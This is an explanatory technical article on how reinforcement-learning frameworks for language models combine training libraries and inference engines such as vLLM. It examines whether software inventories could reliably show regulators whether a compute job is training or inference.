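# Training and serving software in reinforcement learning: can the libraries a job loads still show what kind of job it is?

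## Training, inference and the software that runs them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists mostly of weights, which are numbers stored in large matrices, often many billions of them. The two basic forms of computation on such a model are training, which changes the weights to make the model predict or act better, and inference, which runs the model forward to produce output without changing the weights.

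Engineers long ran training and inference with different programs, usually at different times, so the libraries a job had loaded gave a fair idea of what kind of job it was. Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, needs both kinds of program at once. It is now a standard stage in building a language model, so the rule of thumb needs checking, especially if a law or treaty will rely on it.

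### What each job computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model multiplies a token's numerical representation by a series of weight matrices to compute a probability for every possible next token. Inference consists only of forward passes. After each one, the software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

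Training also begins with a forward pass, usually over text that already includes the continuation the model has to predict. The software measures the error in the model's predictions. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, an optimizer step uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

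The usual estimates of compute come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that the software has to compute gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights, which requires two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, which *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls the usual convention.

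Both figures are approximations that leave out the computation relating each token to all the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text and equals the 2N term when the text is roughly twelve times as long as the model is wide (about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192). Many trainers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which adds a second forward pass and raises the training total to about 8N.

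Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N is the number of active weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 685 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, according to NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Each token therefore takes about 74 billion operations in inference and 222 billion in training. Using the total number of weights for N would overstate both figures by a factor of about 18.

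### Why the two jobs got different software

The threefold difference in arithmetic would not by itself have called for separate programs. Memory did more to drive them apart.

A trainer, the software that computes gradients and updates weights, has to keep far more in memory than the model. It stores a gradient for each weight and, with the common optimizer Adam, two running averages per weight. It also stores the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass has used them. The NVIDIA report calculates the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Before any memory savings, each GPU would need 36.4 GB for weights and gradients, 32.1 GB for the optimizer's data and a master copy of the weights, and 131 GB for activations. The total, 199.5 GB, is well over the 80 GB on a chip such as the H100.

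Much of a trainer's code deals with this overflow. PyTorch, the general-purpose library that most of this software is built on, includes FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), which splits weights, gradients and optimizer data across many GPUs so that each holds only a slice. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed are larger packages for the same general problem.

Inference does not compute gradients, so it needs no optimizer and does not have to store activations for a backward pass. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid processing the whole text again at every step, the software saves two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the cache's size at about 320 KiB per token for a typical model with 70 billion weights.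 At that size, one request with 128,000 tokens takes up about 40 GiB, and a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each take up close to 1 TiB.

Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so older serving systems often reserved cache memory for the longest possible answer and left much of it unused. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, an inference engine that divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as the text grows. A central scheduler directs the process. Engines of this kind also use continuous batching, which means they update the set of active requests after every token so that a new request can immediately replace a finished one.

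Batching is efficient because the chip can read the weights from memory once and use them for many requests. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured the power draw of GPUs running vLLM and found that going from 1 request at a time to 256 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. A trainer can also generate text, but without serving software it does so slowly and wastefully. Ordinary training has little need for such software, because the whole text is available from the start and the trainer can process all its tokens in parallel.

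### Reinforcement learning in one pass

Reinforcement learning gives a trainer a reason to generate a lot of text. The version described here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train a well-known reasoning model. The first version of the reward depended on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it.

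Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 6?" four times. Each answer is a rollout, a response (or, for an agent, a series of actions) that the model generates to learn from. A short program compares each answer with the correct one, 102, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The software then computes each rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group. *DAPO* (2025) defines the advantage as the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example two of the four answers are right, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

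| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 96 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 112 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the update, the trainer runs forward and backward passes over the four rollouts and changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The loop then repeats with new questions and slightly different weights. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have given the model nothing to learn from, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to reduce. One variant in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) skips the division, which would leave advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 in this example.

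The reinforcement learning loop combines inference and training. Generating rollouts is inference because it doesn't change the weights, while the update that follows is training. If the trainer uses each rollout once, a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, so inference accounts for roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. It can take up a much larger share of the time, because generating tokens one at a time leaves the chip waiting for data from memory. This is a strong reason to generate rollouts with a dedicated inference engine, and RL frameworks such as veRL and OpenRLHF are built to coordinate an engine with a trainer.

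### Why regulators want to tell training from inference

Several rules and proposals apply specifically to training, because new capabilities come mostly from training and large training runs need many chips, which are easier to count than ideas. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter plan that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22, while letting people keep using existing models.

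A plan of that kind cannot work by counting operations alone. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights, 10^24 operations are enough to train on about 4.5 trillion tokens or to process about 13.5 trillion tokens for users. The agreement would forbid the first and allow the second. Scher and colleagues therefore have chip monitoring begin by checking whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the same kind of check and adds that an existing model may be good enough to do forbidden research, in which case inspectors would have to look into what the inference was for.

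Cloud companies could do some of this sorting for governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies ask large customers to declare what they are running, then compare the declarations with technical data such as the number of chips, how heavily they are used and how they communicate.

### The argument from software to workload type

A declaration could simply list software. Libraries have names and versions, and most computers can produce such a list automatically, so the idea has an obvious appeal. The reasoning behind it goes like this:

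Premise 1: An outsider, such as a regulator or a cloud company, can find out what software a job uses.

Premise 2: Training jobs and inference jobs load different software.

Premise 3: The category that a rule assigns to a job follows from what the job itself does.

A software inventory is a record of the packages, libraries and launch settings that a job uses. It reveals the job's workload type, which is the category, such as training or inference, that the rule assigns to the job.

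*Governing Through the Cloud* describes a workload as a task "defined by a specific instance of software". However, its method of classifying workloads relies mainly on hardware measurements, because cloud companies can see how busy a customer's chips are but, by design, normally cannot inspect the customer's code.

Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on cooperation, but the technology works where operators and users agree to it. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, built a tool that records the shared libraries each process loads and, for Python programs, the packages they import. Trainers and inference engines are largely Python programs, so without the package imports the record would show only that Python was running. On LUMI, a European supercomputer, the tool covered 13,448 jobs from twelve volunteers. It identified a program with an uninformative name as a climate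 model by its resemblance to known copies. Job names and lists of loaded modules had proved unreliable for identifying programs, since users can choose any name and often load modules they don't need. But the tool could not inspect the contents of containers, the sealed packages in which AI software often ships.

Without special tools, an outsider learns much less. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to choose hardware for inference on shared clusters, used the scheduler's records of 500,000 jobs and could identify only 903 as resembling vLLM. The records show how heavily each job used the machine and how it ended, but they contain no model names. The low count could mean that few people on that cluster ran vLLM, or that many did and the records didn't show it. The job scripts might have shown which, but the researchers did not read them, to protect users' privacy.

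An operator with something to hide would naturally submit a false list, which would violate Premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 can fail even when the list is complete and everyone is honest.

Premise 2 has good recent support. Wang and colleagues ran their fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further, on Transformers and Accelerate, and their main inference jobs on vLLM. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) records network traffic from Llama training under Megatron-LM and from inference under vLLM. *Minos* (2026), a study of how GPU programs use power, uses torchtune for training and vLLM for inference. Three groups with different purposes thus used different software for training and inference. However, the researchers chose these jobs as clear examples of one or the other, so the jobs show what people use when they want only to train or only to serve, not how often a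 real job loads both kinds of library.

The premise that a job's libraries show what kind of job it is can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, vLLM means inference and Megatron-LM means training, so a single job that properly uses both refutes the premise. On a looser reading, it is enough for some combination of entries in the whole inventory, including launch settings, to point to one category. That version could hold even if many jobs mix training and inference, but it would need updating. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that any method of classifying workloads has to keep pace with changes in software packages.

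Premise 3 may be the weakest of the three, although it seems obvious. A server that answers arithmetic questions performs the same computation whether a pupil reads the answers or a training job in another building uses them to update a model. If a rule counts only changes to the weights as training, the server is doing inference in both cases. If the rule covers everything that contributes to a training run, the server in the second case is part of the run, but an inventory of its own software may not show this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats how finely a verifier should define a type of workload as an open question, and says that a model answering questions about sports will probably look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity.

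## Reinforcement-learning frameworks that contain an inference engine

Early reinforcement learning systems for language models often generated rollouts with little more than ordinary training code, and generation took up most of their running time. Developers sped up generation by putting serving software inside the training job. Such a job now typically loads both a training library, such as DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM, and an inference engine, such as vLLM.

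### Why generation was the slow part

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people prefer. The framework used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that typically involves four models. The actor is the model in training. A reward model scores its responses, and a critic, which also learns during the run, predicts those scores. The reference model is a frozen copy of the original actor, and the software penalizes the actor for drifting too far from it.

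Yao and colleagues put generation at about 20% of the total computation. The earlier estimate of a quarter also comes to 20% once it includes a forward pass through the reference model, which raises the total from 8N to 10N operations per token. Yet generation took most of the time in Yao and colleagues' breakdown of a run with a small actor of 1.3 billion weights.

The prompts and answers in the benchmark had 256 tokens each. A trainer can process all 512 tokens of a finished example in one pass, but generating the answer takes 256 passes, one for each new token. Each of these passes reads all the weights from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic. For a model with 13 billion two-byte weights, the reads total 26 GB per pass, or about 6.7 TB for the whole answer.

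Larger batches speed up generation, but every answer in a batch needs room for its KV cache, and in a training job the gradients and optimizer data already fill much of the memory. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took about 80% of the training time for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on A100 GPUs, and that larger batches made it much faster. The paper says earlier frameworks left too little memory for large batches because they put all the models on the same GPUs.

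### From a combined engine to two separate ones

DeepSpeed-Chat uses a Hybrid Engine that switches the actor between training and generation modes. For training, it uses ZeRO, DeepSpeed's method of splitting weights, gradients and optimizer data across GPUs. For generation, it uses tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold a slice of every weight matrix and work on the same token together, along with a KV cache and faster low-level code. Yao and colleagues reported that this made generation up to 9 times faster than with Hugging Face's software and up to 15 times faster than with Colossal-AI, another framework of the time.

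Microsoft shipped the training and inference code in a single package, `deepspeed`, so a software inventory would have shown one name for both kinds of work. An inspector who took DeepSpeed for training software would have classified the job correctly, but could not have told from the name that the job spent much of its time on generation.

OpenRLHF combines existing programs. Ray, a general tool for running programs across many machines, starts and coordinates the processes, DeepSpeed does the training, and vLLM generates the rollouts. In tests by Hu and colleagues on 16 or 32 A800 GPUs, depending on the size of the model, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned themselves. For a model with 7 billion weights, generating answers to 1,024 prompts took 263 seconds instead of 590. The training phase took longer, at 171 seconds instead of 126,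 but this increase was much smaller than the time saved in generation.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, described the system that became veRL, whose developers now write its name as verl. One controller program directs the whole loop, and each model can use a different training library (Megatron-LM, PyTorch's FSDP or DeepSpeed), with vLLM for generation. The paper reports throughput 1.53 to 20.57 times as high as that of earlier systems. The wide range comes mostly from differences between the baselines, as the results for PPO show:

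| Baseline | Average gain | Largest gain | How the baseline generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67× | 7.84× | Hybrid Engine, on the GPUs that also trained |
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25× | 5.93× | vLLM, on separate GPUs |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52× | 20.57× | Same layout as in training, no KV cache |

The tests used Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights on up to 128 A100 GPUs. Throughput was the number of prompt and response tokens in a batch divided by the time for one full iteration. The figure of 20.57 comes from the comparison with NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, which spent up to 81% of each iteration on generation because it had no KV cache. That figure therefore mainly measures how slow generation can be without serving techniques.

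The comparison with OpenRLHF is better evidence about HybridFlow's own design, since both systems used vLLM. It produced the lowest figure, 1.53, for a model with 7 billion weights trained on 128 GPUs with ReMax, an algorithm that has no critic. The researchers made every response 1,024 tokens long because some of the baselines might not have had continuous batching. That was fair to the baselines, but it doesn't show how the systems would compare on real rollouts, which vary a lot in length.

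### What the frameworks support now

Version 0.9.1 of verl can train with FSDP or Megatron-LM and generate with vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face's Transformers library. In verl's documentation, *Engine Workers* lists three more training backends, VeOmni, TorchTitan and Automodel, and *TensorRT-LLM Backend* covers NVIDIA's inference engine. The project lists ByteDance, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research and Amazon among its adopters and contributors. Companies therefore commonly use training and serving software together, in many combinations.

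The engine's role inside the job has also changed. Until recently, verl ran the engine as part of the training program, which handed it a whole batch of prompts at a time. Version 0.7, announced in January 2026, removed that mode. The engine now runs as a server that accepts individual requests and batches them as they arrive, much as it would when serving the public. This suits agents, whose rollouts may take several turns and pause while a tool runs.

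The server design also removes the need for deep changes to the engine. Sheng and colleagues had replaced vLLM's cache manager with their own. An inspector in 2024 might therefore have recognized a training job by its altered copy of vLLM, but that clue is now much weaker.

OpenRLHF still combines Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed, according to its documentation page *Architecture Foundation*, but its advice on placement has reversed. The 2024 paper argued for spreading the models over different GPUs. The documentation page *Hybrid Engine* now recommends colocated placement, in which the trainer and the inference engine take turns on the same GPUs, wherever memory allows. It still recommends separate groups of GPUs for models with 70 billion weights or more. The change was possible because both programs can now release most of their memory while they wait. OpenRLHF's Hybrid Engine coordinates two independent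 engines, unlike the DeepSpeed-Chat feature of the same name.

### One iteration on shared GPUs

A code walkthrough traces how this works in verl: *How do the FSDP actor and the vLLM rollout share the same GPUs?* The example has four GPUs with 80 GB each and a model, Qwen3-8B, with about 9 billion weights. FSDP, the trainer, keeps a quarter of the weights and optimizer data on each GPU. vLLM runs four engines, one per GPU, and each needs a complete copy of the model. An iteration goes as follows:

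1. Each engine wakes up and reclaims GPU memory for its weights. The memory contains only leftover data at this point.
2. The trainer sends the current weights. It assembles them one matrix at a time from the four quarters and passes them on in portions of about half a gigabyte. Trainer and engine are separate processes and cannot normally read each other's memory, so they use CUDA IPC, an NVIDIA mechanism that lets one process open a region of another's GPU memory. The engine then copies the weights directly, without a detour through the CPU.
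3. The engine reclaims memory for its KV cache.
4. The engines generate eight responses to each of eight prompts. That makes 64 rollouts, or about 16 per engine.
5. The engines go to sleep and release the memory for both the weights and the cache.
6. The trainer runs forward and backward passes over the scored rollouts, and each GPU updates its own quarter of the weights. The engines then wake up again and receive the new version.

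The trainer in this example stays in GPU memory while vLLM generates. Its optimizer data and master weights take up three four-byte numbers per weight, or about 27 GB on each GPU. vLLM can use a quarter of the memory, 20 GB, and a full copy of the model at two bytes per weight takes up about 18 GB of that. OpenRLHF's version can put DeepSpeed into sleep mode as well, which leaves more memory for vLLM.

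The documentation page vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two main levels of sleep:

- At level 1, vLLM copies the weights to the computer's main memory and discards the KV cache. This is the natural choice when the same model will resume later.
- At level 2, it discards the weights too. This suits reinforcement learning, where the old weights are about to become useless anyway, and it spares the main memory, which a colocated trainer may need for its own data.

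Even level 2 preserves a little data, such as tables that vLLM sets up while loading the model. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash split over four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 GiB on each GPU and moves only 2.35 GiB to main memory. On waking, vLLM can restore the weights and the cache separately. Steps 1 and 3 are separate because loading the new weights before allocating the cache leaves more memory free for the update.

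Sleep releases memory without ending the process, so an inventory of running software would list both vLLM and the trainer, whichever was working at the time. vLLM's developers clearly expect such arrangements, since their documentation includes a short example program, *rlhf colocate*, in which a training process and vLLM share GPUs. They also recommend sleep mode for saving money between bursts of ordinary inference, so the setting alone does not prove that a job involves training.

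### Rearranging the weights

Step 2 involves more than copying because trainers and inference engines work best with different layouts. Training needs so much memory that it is often best to spread one copy of the model over many GPUs. Generation does little arithmetic per token, so splitting the model that finely leaves the GPUs underused, and it is usually better to run more copies on fewer GPUs each. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs with a trainer that split the model eight ways. For a model with 7 billion weights, using a two-way split for generation instead cut generation time by 60%. For one with 13 billion weights, a four-way split was best and cut the time by 36%. Splitting the model into even fewer parts did not help, because each GPU then had to hold more of the cache as well as more of the model.

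Resharding means moving the weights from one layout to the other. The following example, simplified from one in the HybridFlow paper, uses four GPUs. In training, each GPU holds a quarter of the model. Generation uses two copies of the model, each split across two GPUs, so every GPU needs half.

| GPU | Training | Generation, usual grouping | Generation, HybridFlow's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarter 1 | Quarters 1 and 2 | Quarters 1 and 2 |
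| 2 | Quarter 2 | Quarters 3 and 4 | Quarters 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Quarter 3 | Quarters 1 and 2 | Quarters 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Quarter 4 | Quarters 3 and 4 | Quarters 3 and 4 |

The usual grouping puts neighbouring GPUs into the same copy, so GPUs 1 and 2 form one complete model and GPUs 3 and 4 another. GPU 2 then needs quarters 3 and 4 for generation but holds quarter 2 from training, while GPU 3 needs quarters 1 and 2 but holds quarter 3. Both must keep their training quarter in memory alongside the half they need for generation. The straightforward way to switch from training to generation is also wasteful, because every GPU collects the entire model and then discards half of it.

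HybridFlow pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3 and GPU 2 with GPU 4. Each GPU can then reuse the quarter of the weights it already has and needs only one more quarter, which it gets from its neighbour. For a model with 7 billion weights, or 14 GB at two bytes per weight, each GPU receives 3.5 GB instead of 10.5 GB. Its memory for weights peaks at 7 GB instead of 14 GB, and it stores no duplicates.

In general, suppose training splits a model of size M into *a* parts and generation splits it into *b* parts, where *b* is smaller than *a* and divides it. Each GPU already holds M/*a* and needs M/*b*, so it receives M/*b* − M/*a*. In the example above, that is M/2 − M/4, or a quarter of the model. The saving disappears when every GPU needs a full copy, as in the Qwen3-8B run, because each GPU then has to collect the missing three quarters regardless of how the software groups the GPUs.

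In the tests, HybridFlow's method shortened the transition from training to generation by 55% on average, and by up to 89%, or 78 seconds, for models with 70 billion weights. The largest savings arose partly because OpenRLHF ran training and generation on different GPUs and had to send the weights between them.

### One job with both kinds of software

Hu and colleagues published the command for training a 70-billion-weight model on 16 A100 GPUs, which shows what an honest declaration of such a job would contain. A single command, `pip install openrlhf[vllm]`, installs both the framework and the inference engine. The user then starts Ray and submits one job, which runs the program `train_ppo_ray`.

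The options in the command give four GPUs to each of the four PPO models, but they also make the actor share its GPUs with the reference model and the critic share with the reward model. These four models therefore take up eight GPUs. The other eight run four vLLM engines with two GPUs each. Hu and colleagues assign DeepSpeed to the four models and vLLM to generation, so a record of the job's parts would look roughly like this:

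| Part of the job | GPUs | What it does | Main library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None assigned | Starts and coordinates the other parts | Ray |
| Actor | 4, shared with reference | Forward and backward passes, optimizer steps | DeepSpeed |
| Reference model | Same 4 as actor | Forward passes only | DeepSpeed |
| Critic | 4, shared with reward model | Forward and backward passes, optimizer steps | DeepSpeed |
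| Reward model | Same 4 as critic | Forward passes only | DeepSpeed |
| Four vLLM engines | 8 | Generate rollouts | vLLM |

This command puts the trainer and the engines on different GPUs, but a job that colocates them loads the same libraries. OpenRLHF's current example, which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, puts the actor, the reference model and two vLLM engines on the same four GPUs. It checks the answers with a short Python function, so it needs no reward model, but it still loads DeepSpeed, vLLM and Ray.

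Premise 2, that training jobs and inference jobs load different software, fails for a job like this. A rule that classifies vLLM as inference and DeepSpeed as training would put the job in both categories, even though its owner has declared everything truthfully. The rule could still treat the combination as a sign of reinforcement learning, and the name OpenRLHF would be a strong hint. But it could not treat an inference engine as evidence that a job only does inference.

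Libraries are a better guide to the kind of job if the inspector checks each process separately. The processes that run vLLM only generate text, and those that change weights use DeepSpeed. SIREN, the tool that Jakobsche and colleagues tested on LUMI, records libraries for each process, so in principle it could show this division if it can see inside the containers.

Even then the match is imperfect, because training libraries also do inference. Two of the four DeepSpeed models in the table, the reference model and the reward model, only run forward passes. Sheng and colleagues used Megatron-LM, FSDP and DeepSpeed for both training and single forward passes, and reserved vLLM for generating text token by token. A process that loads DeepSpeed could therefore train a model, but an inspector would need more evidence, such as the presence of an optimizer, to know that it does.

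verl also began running the trainer and the inference engine in separate processes only recently. SGLang moved to its own process in version 0.6, according to the release notes. vLLM followed in version 0.7.1, when verl's developers moved the part that runs the model out of the training process and began to pass weights through CUDA IPC. Before that, an inventory of each process could have found a trainer and an inference engine together. Some overlap may remain, since verl's documentation still describes a "hybrid worker" that combines the actor with the rollout engine, and such a worker may import engine code to communicate with vLLM. A rule that relied on separate processes would depend on an engineering choice that the developers could change in any release.

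## Inference servers that work for a training run

When a trainer and an inference engine take turns on the same GPUs, every machine in the job loads both kinds of software. If they run on different machines, the two kinds of software stay separate, as the rule of thumb assumes, but many machines in the training run load nothing that looks like training software.

Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe a run of this kind in *INTELLECT-3*. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, on 60 machines with eight H200 GPUs each. Sixteen machines ran the trainer, which used PyTorch's FSDP, and the other 44 ran vLLM. Each of the 44 was an independent server that accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's public API. The developers added two commands, one to load new weights and one to restore the original model between experiments. A small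 program called the orchestrator, which needed no GPU, sent out prompts, collected the rollouts and passed them to the trainer in batches.

Apart from the two added commands, the 44 machines did what any vLLM server does. A record of the libraries they loaded would have suggested that 73% of the run's GPUs were doing inference.

### Generating and training at the same time

In the simplest version of the loop, the trainer waits for a complete batch of rollouts, and the engine then waits for the updated weights. If the two run on separate machines, one group is always idle. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that generating 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each from a model with 32 billion weights would take 3.7 hours on one H100 and 28 minutes on eight. Rollouts also vary in length, so most of the GPUs are idle while the last few finish.

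In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the servers generate the next batch with the weights they already have while the trainer computes an update from the previous one. The servers and the trainer need separate GPUs, since a colocated engine has to stop while the trainer uses its GPUs. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *AREAL*, from SGLang and Megatron's core library. It trained models up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and the models scored as well or better.

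Hugging Face compared sixteen open-source libraries and found that they had converged on using separate groups of GPUs for inference and training. However, it picked libraries designed for asynchronous training, so the survey shows how developers build asynchronous systems but not how many developers prefer them. Running inference and training on the same GPUs takes fewer GPUs, and OpenRLHF still recommends it for all but the largest models.

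### New weights in the middle of an answer

New weights can arrive while hundreds of rollouts are unfinished. Waiting for them to finish would bring back the idle time, and discarding them would waste work. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) instead pauses the engine briefly, replaces the weights and lets each rollout continue from where it stopped. A single rollout can then contain text from several versions of the model, starting with the oldest.

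After a weight update, the KV cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights. Fu and colleagues discard the cache and recompute it. Piché and colleagues keep it, which saves time, and found that this moved the output only slightly further from what the current model would have written.

They tested the method on a model with 7 billion weights, using 48 H100 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. The model reached the same reward in about half the time a conventional system would have needed. They estimated the conventional system's speed from measurements on fewer GPUs, so the factor of two is approximate. Senghaas and colleagues saw a similar effect in their larger run, where each update took about 1,500 seconds with mid-answer weight changes and more than twice as long without them.

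### Limits on staleness

When the inference servers and the trainer work in parallel, the weights that produced a rollout are some number of updates old by the time the trainer uses it. This is called policy staleness. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, estimates staleness by dividing the number of rollouts in progress by the number each update uses. With 2,048 in progress and 512 per update, a rollout would be about four updates old.

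Too much staleness harms training, because the trainer learns from the successes and mistakes of an older version of the model. In experiments by Piché and colleagues, conventional training still worked with 32 updates per batch of rollouts but broke down with 64.

One remedy is to stop the servers from getting too far ahead. Fu and colleagues request rollout number *n* only if

⌊(*n* − 1) / *B*⌋ ≤ *i* + *η*

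*B* is the number of rollouts per update, *i* is the number of updates so far, *η* is the permitted staleness, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *B* = 512 and *η* = 4, the system can request 2,560 rollouts before the first update and 512 more after each one. With *η* = 0, the system is synchronous.

This rule limits the amount of outstanding work, not the age of each rollout, so an unusually long answer can still become older than the limit before it reaches the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) likewise treats its own threshold as a cap on work in progress. Senghaas and colleagues check each rollout and discard any whose text came from more than eight versions of the model.

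Many systems also correct for the staleness that remains. They multiply a token's effect on the update by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much. Piché and colleagues cap this ratio at 5 so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update.

A delay of an update or two seems to do little damage. *DORA* (2026) analyses 365,120 responses from a run with a staleness limit of three. Responses from the current weights were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those one update old. The gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. This is evidence about the quality of the answers, not direct evidence of how much a model learns from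 them.

Staleness limits also mean that the servers need frequent new weights from the trainer. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that learned to operate computers, using 256 GPUs for training and 256 for generation. Its rollouts could come from weights at most four updates old. The run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes, so a server that received no new weights for half an hour would have produced rollouts too old to use.

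### vLLM's interface for new weights

RL frameworks used to have their own code for sending weights to vLLM, usually as an extension to the engine. In May 2026 vLLM's developers presented a standard interface, which Hao, Hegde and colleagues explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*. A transfer has four phases:

1. **Initialization:** the trainer and the servers open a communication channel. This happens once, before training begins.
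2. **Start:** the trainer announces an update, and the servers prepare to receive it.
3. **Update:** the trainer sends the weights, either all at once or in several portions.
4. **Finish:** the servers do any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to a more compact number format.

The first version could send weights between separate GPUs through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, or between processes on the same GPU through CUDA IPC. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* now lists six methods, including one that sends only the weights that have changed.

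Before a transfer, the trainer normally pauses generation. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to do this:

| Mode | Unfinished answers | New requests during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | vLLM stops them and returns the partial text | vLLM rejects them |
| Wait | vLLM completes those already running | vLLM rejects them |
| Keep | vLLM freezes them and continues after the update | vLLM puts them in a queue |

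"Keep" allows the mid-answer updates described above, and the user can choose whether to clear the KV cache. vLLM can also label each token in an answer with the version of the weights that produced it. For example, the first 3,000 tokens might carry label 41 and the rest label 42. These labels help the trainer measure staleness.

Pausing is harder when a mixture of experts runs on many engines, because all of them must join each forward pass. In earlier versions, one engine could pause while another was waiting for it to join a pass, and both would wait forever. Now an engine that receives a pause command stops scheduling its own work but still joins passes that others have begun. The engines stop together once a periodic check finds that all of them have received the command. The team behind prime-rl, the framework that trained INTELLECT-3, tried the new interface with the model GLM-5.1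 on 16 inference machines and 16 trainer machines. The run stayed stable for more than 100 updates.

The standard interface removes another clue for inspectors. Every current copy of vLLM includes the transfer code, so a server no longer needs a special extension to work with a trainer. The trainer can follow the documented format without having vLLM installed. An accurate inventory could therefore list only training software on one group of machines and only inference software on the other, although the launch settings might still reveal the connection.

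### Sending a trillion weights in under eight seconds

Separate placement would be impractical if each update took too long to reach the servers. A test in August 2026 showed that this is not a problem even for very large models. Hao, Hegde and colleagues report the results for Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*.

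The test used 48 machines with eight H100s each, 32 for the trainer and 16 for inference. The inference machines held four copies of the model, each spread over four machines. Each copy is about 2 TB at two bytes per weight, so updating all four means moving about 8 TB. The system moved 7.9 TB in 7.53 seconds, or slightly more than 1 TB per second.

An ordinary broadcast would have sent the whole model to each of the 128 inference GPUs, about 256 TB in total, and each GPU would have discarded most of it. The new method sends each GPU only the part it needs. To find that part, vLLM first does a trial load of the model with dummy matrices that have the right shapes but contain no numbers, and records how the loading code splits and rearranges each matrix. During an update, the inference GPUs use this record to fetch the right pieces directly from the trainer GPUs that hold them. On four machines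 with Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, the method took 3.49 seconds, compared with 64.72 seconds for a broadcast.

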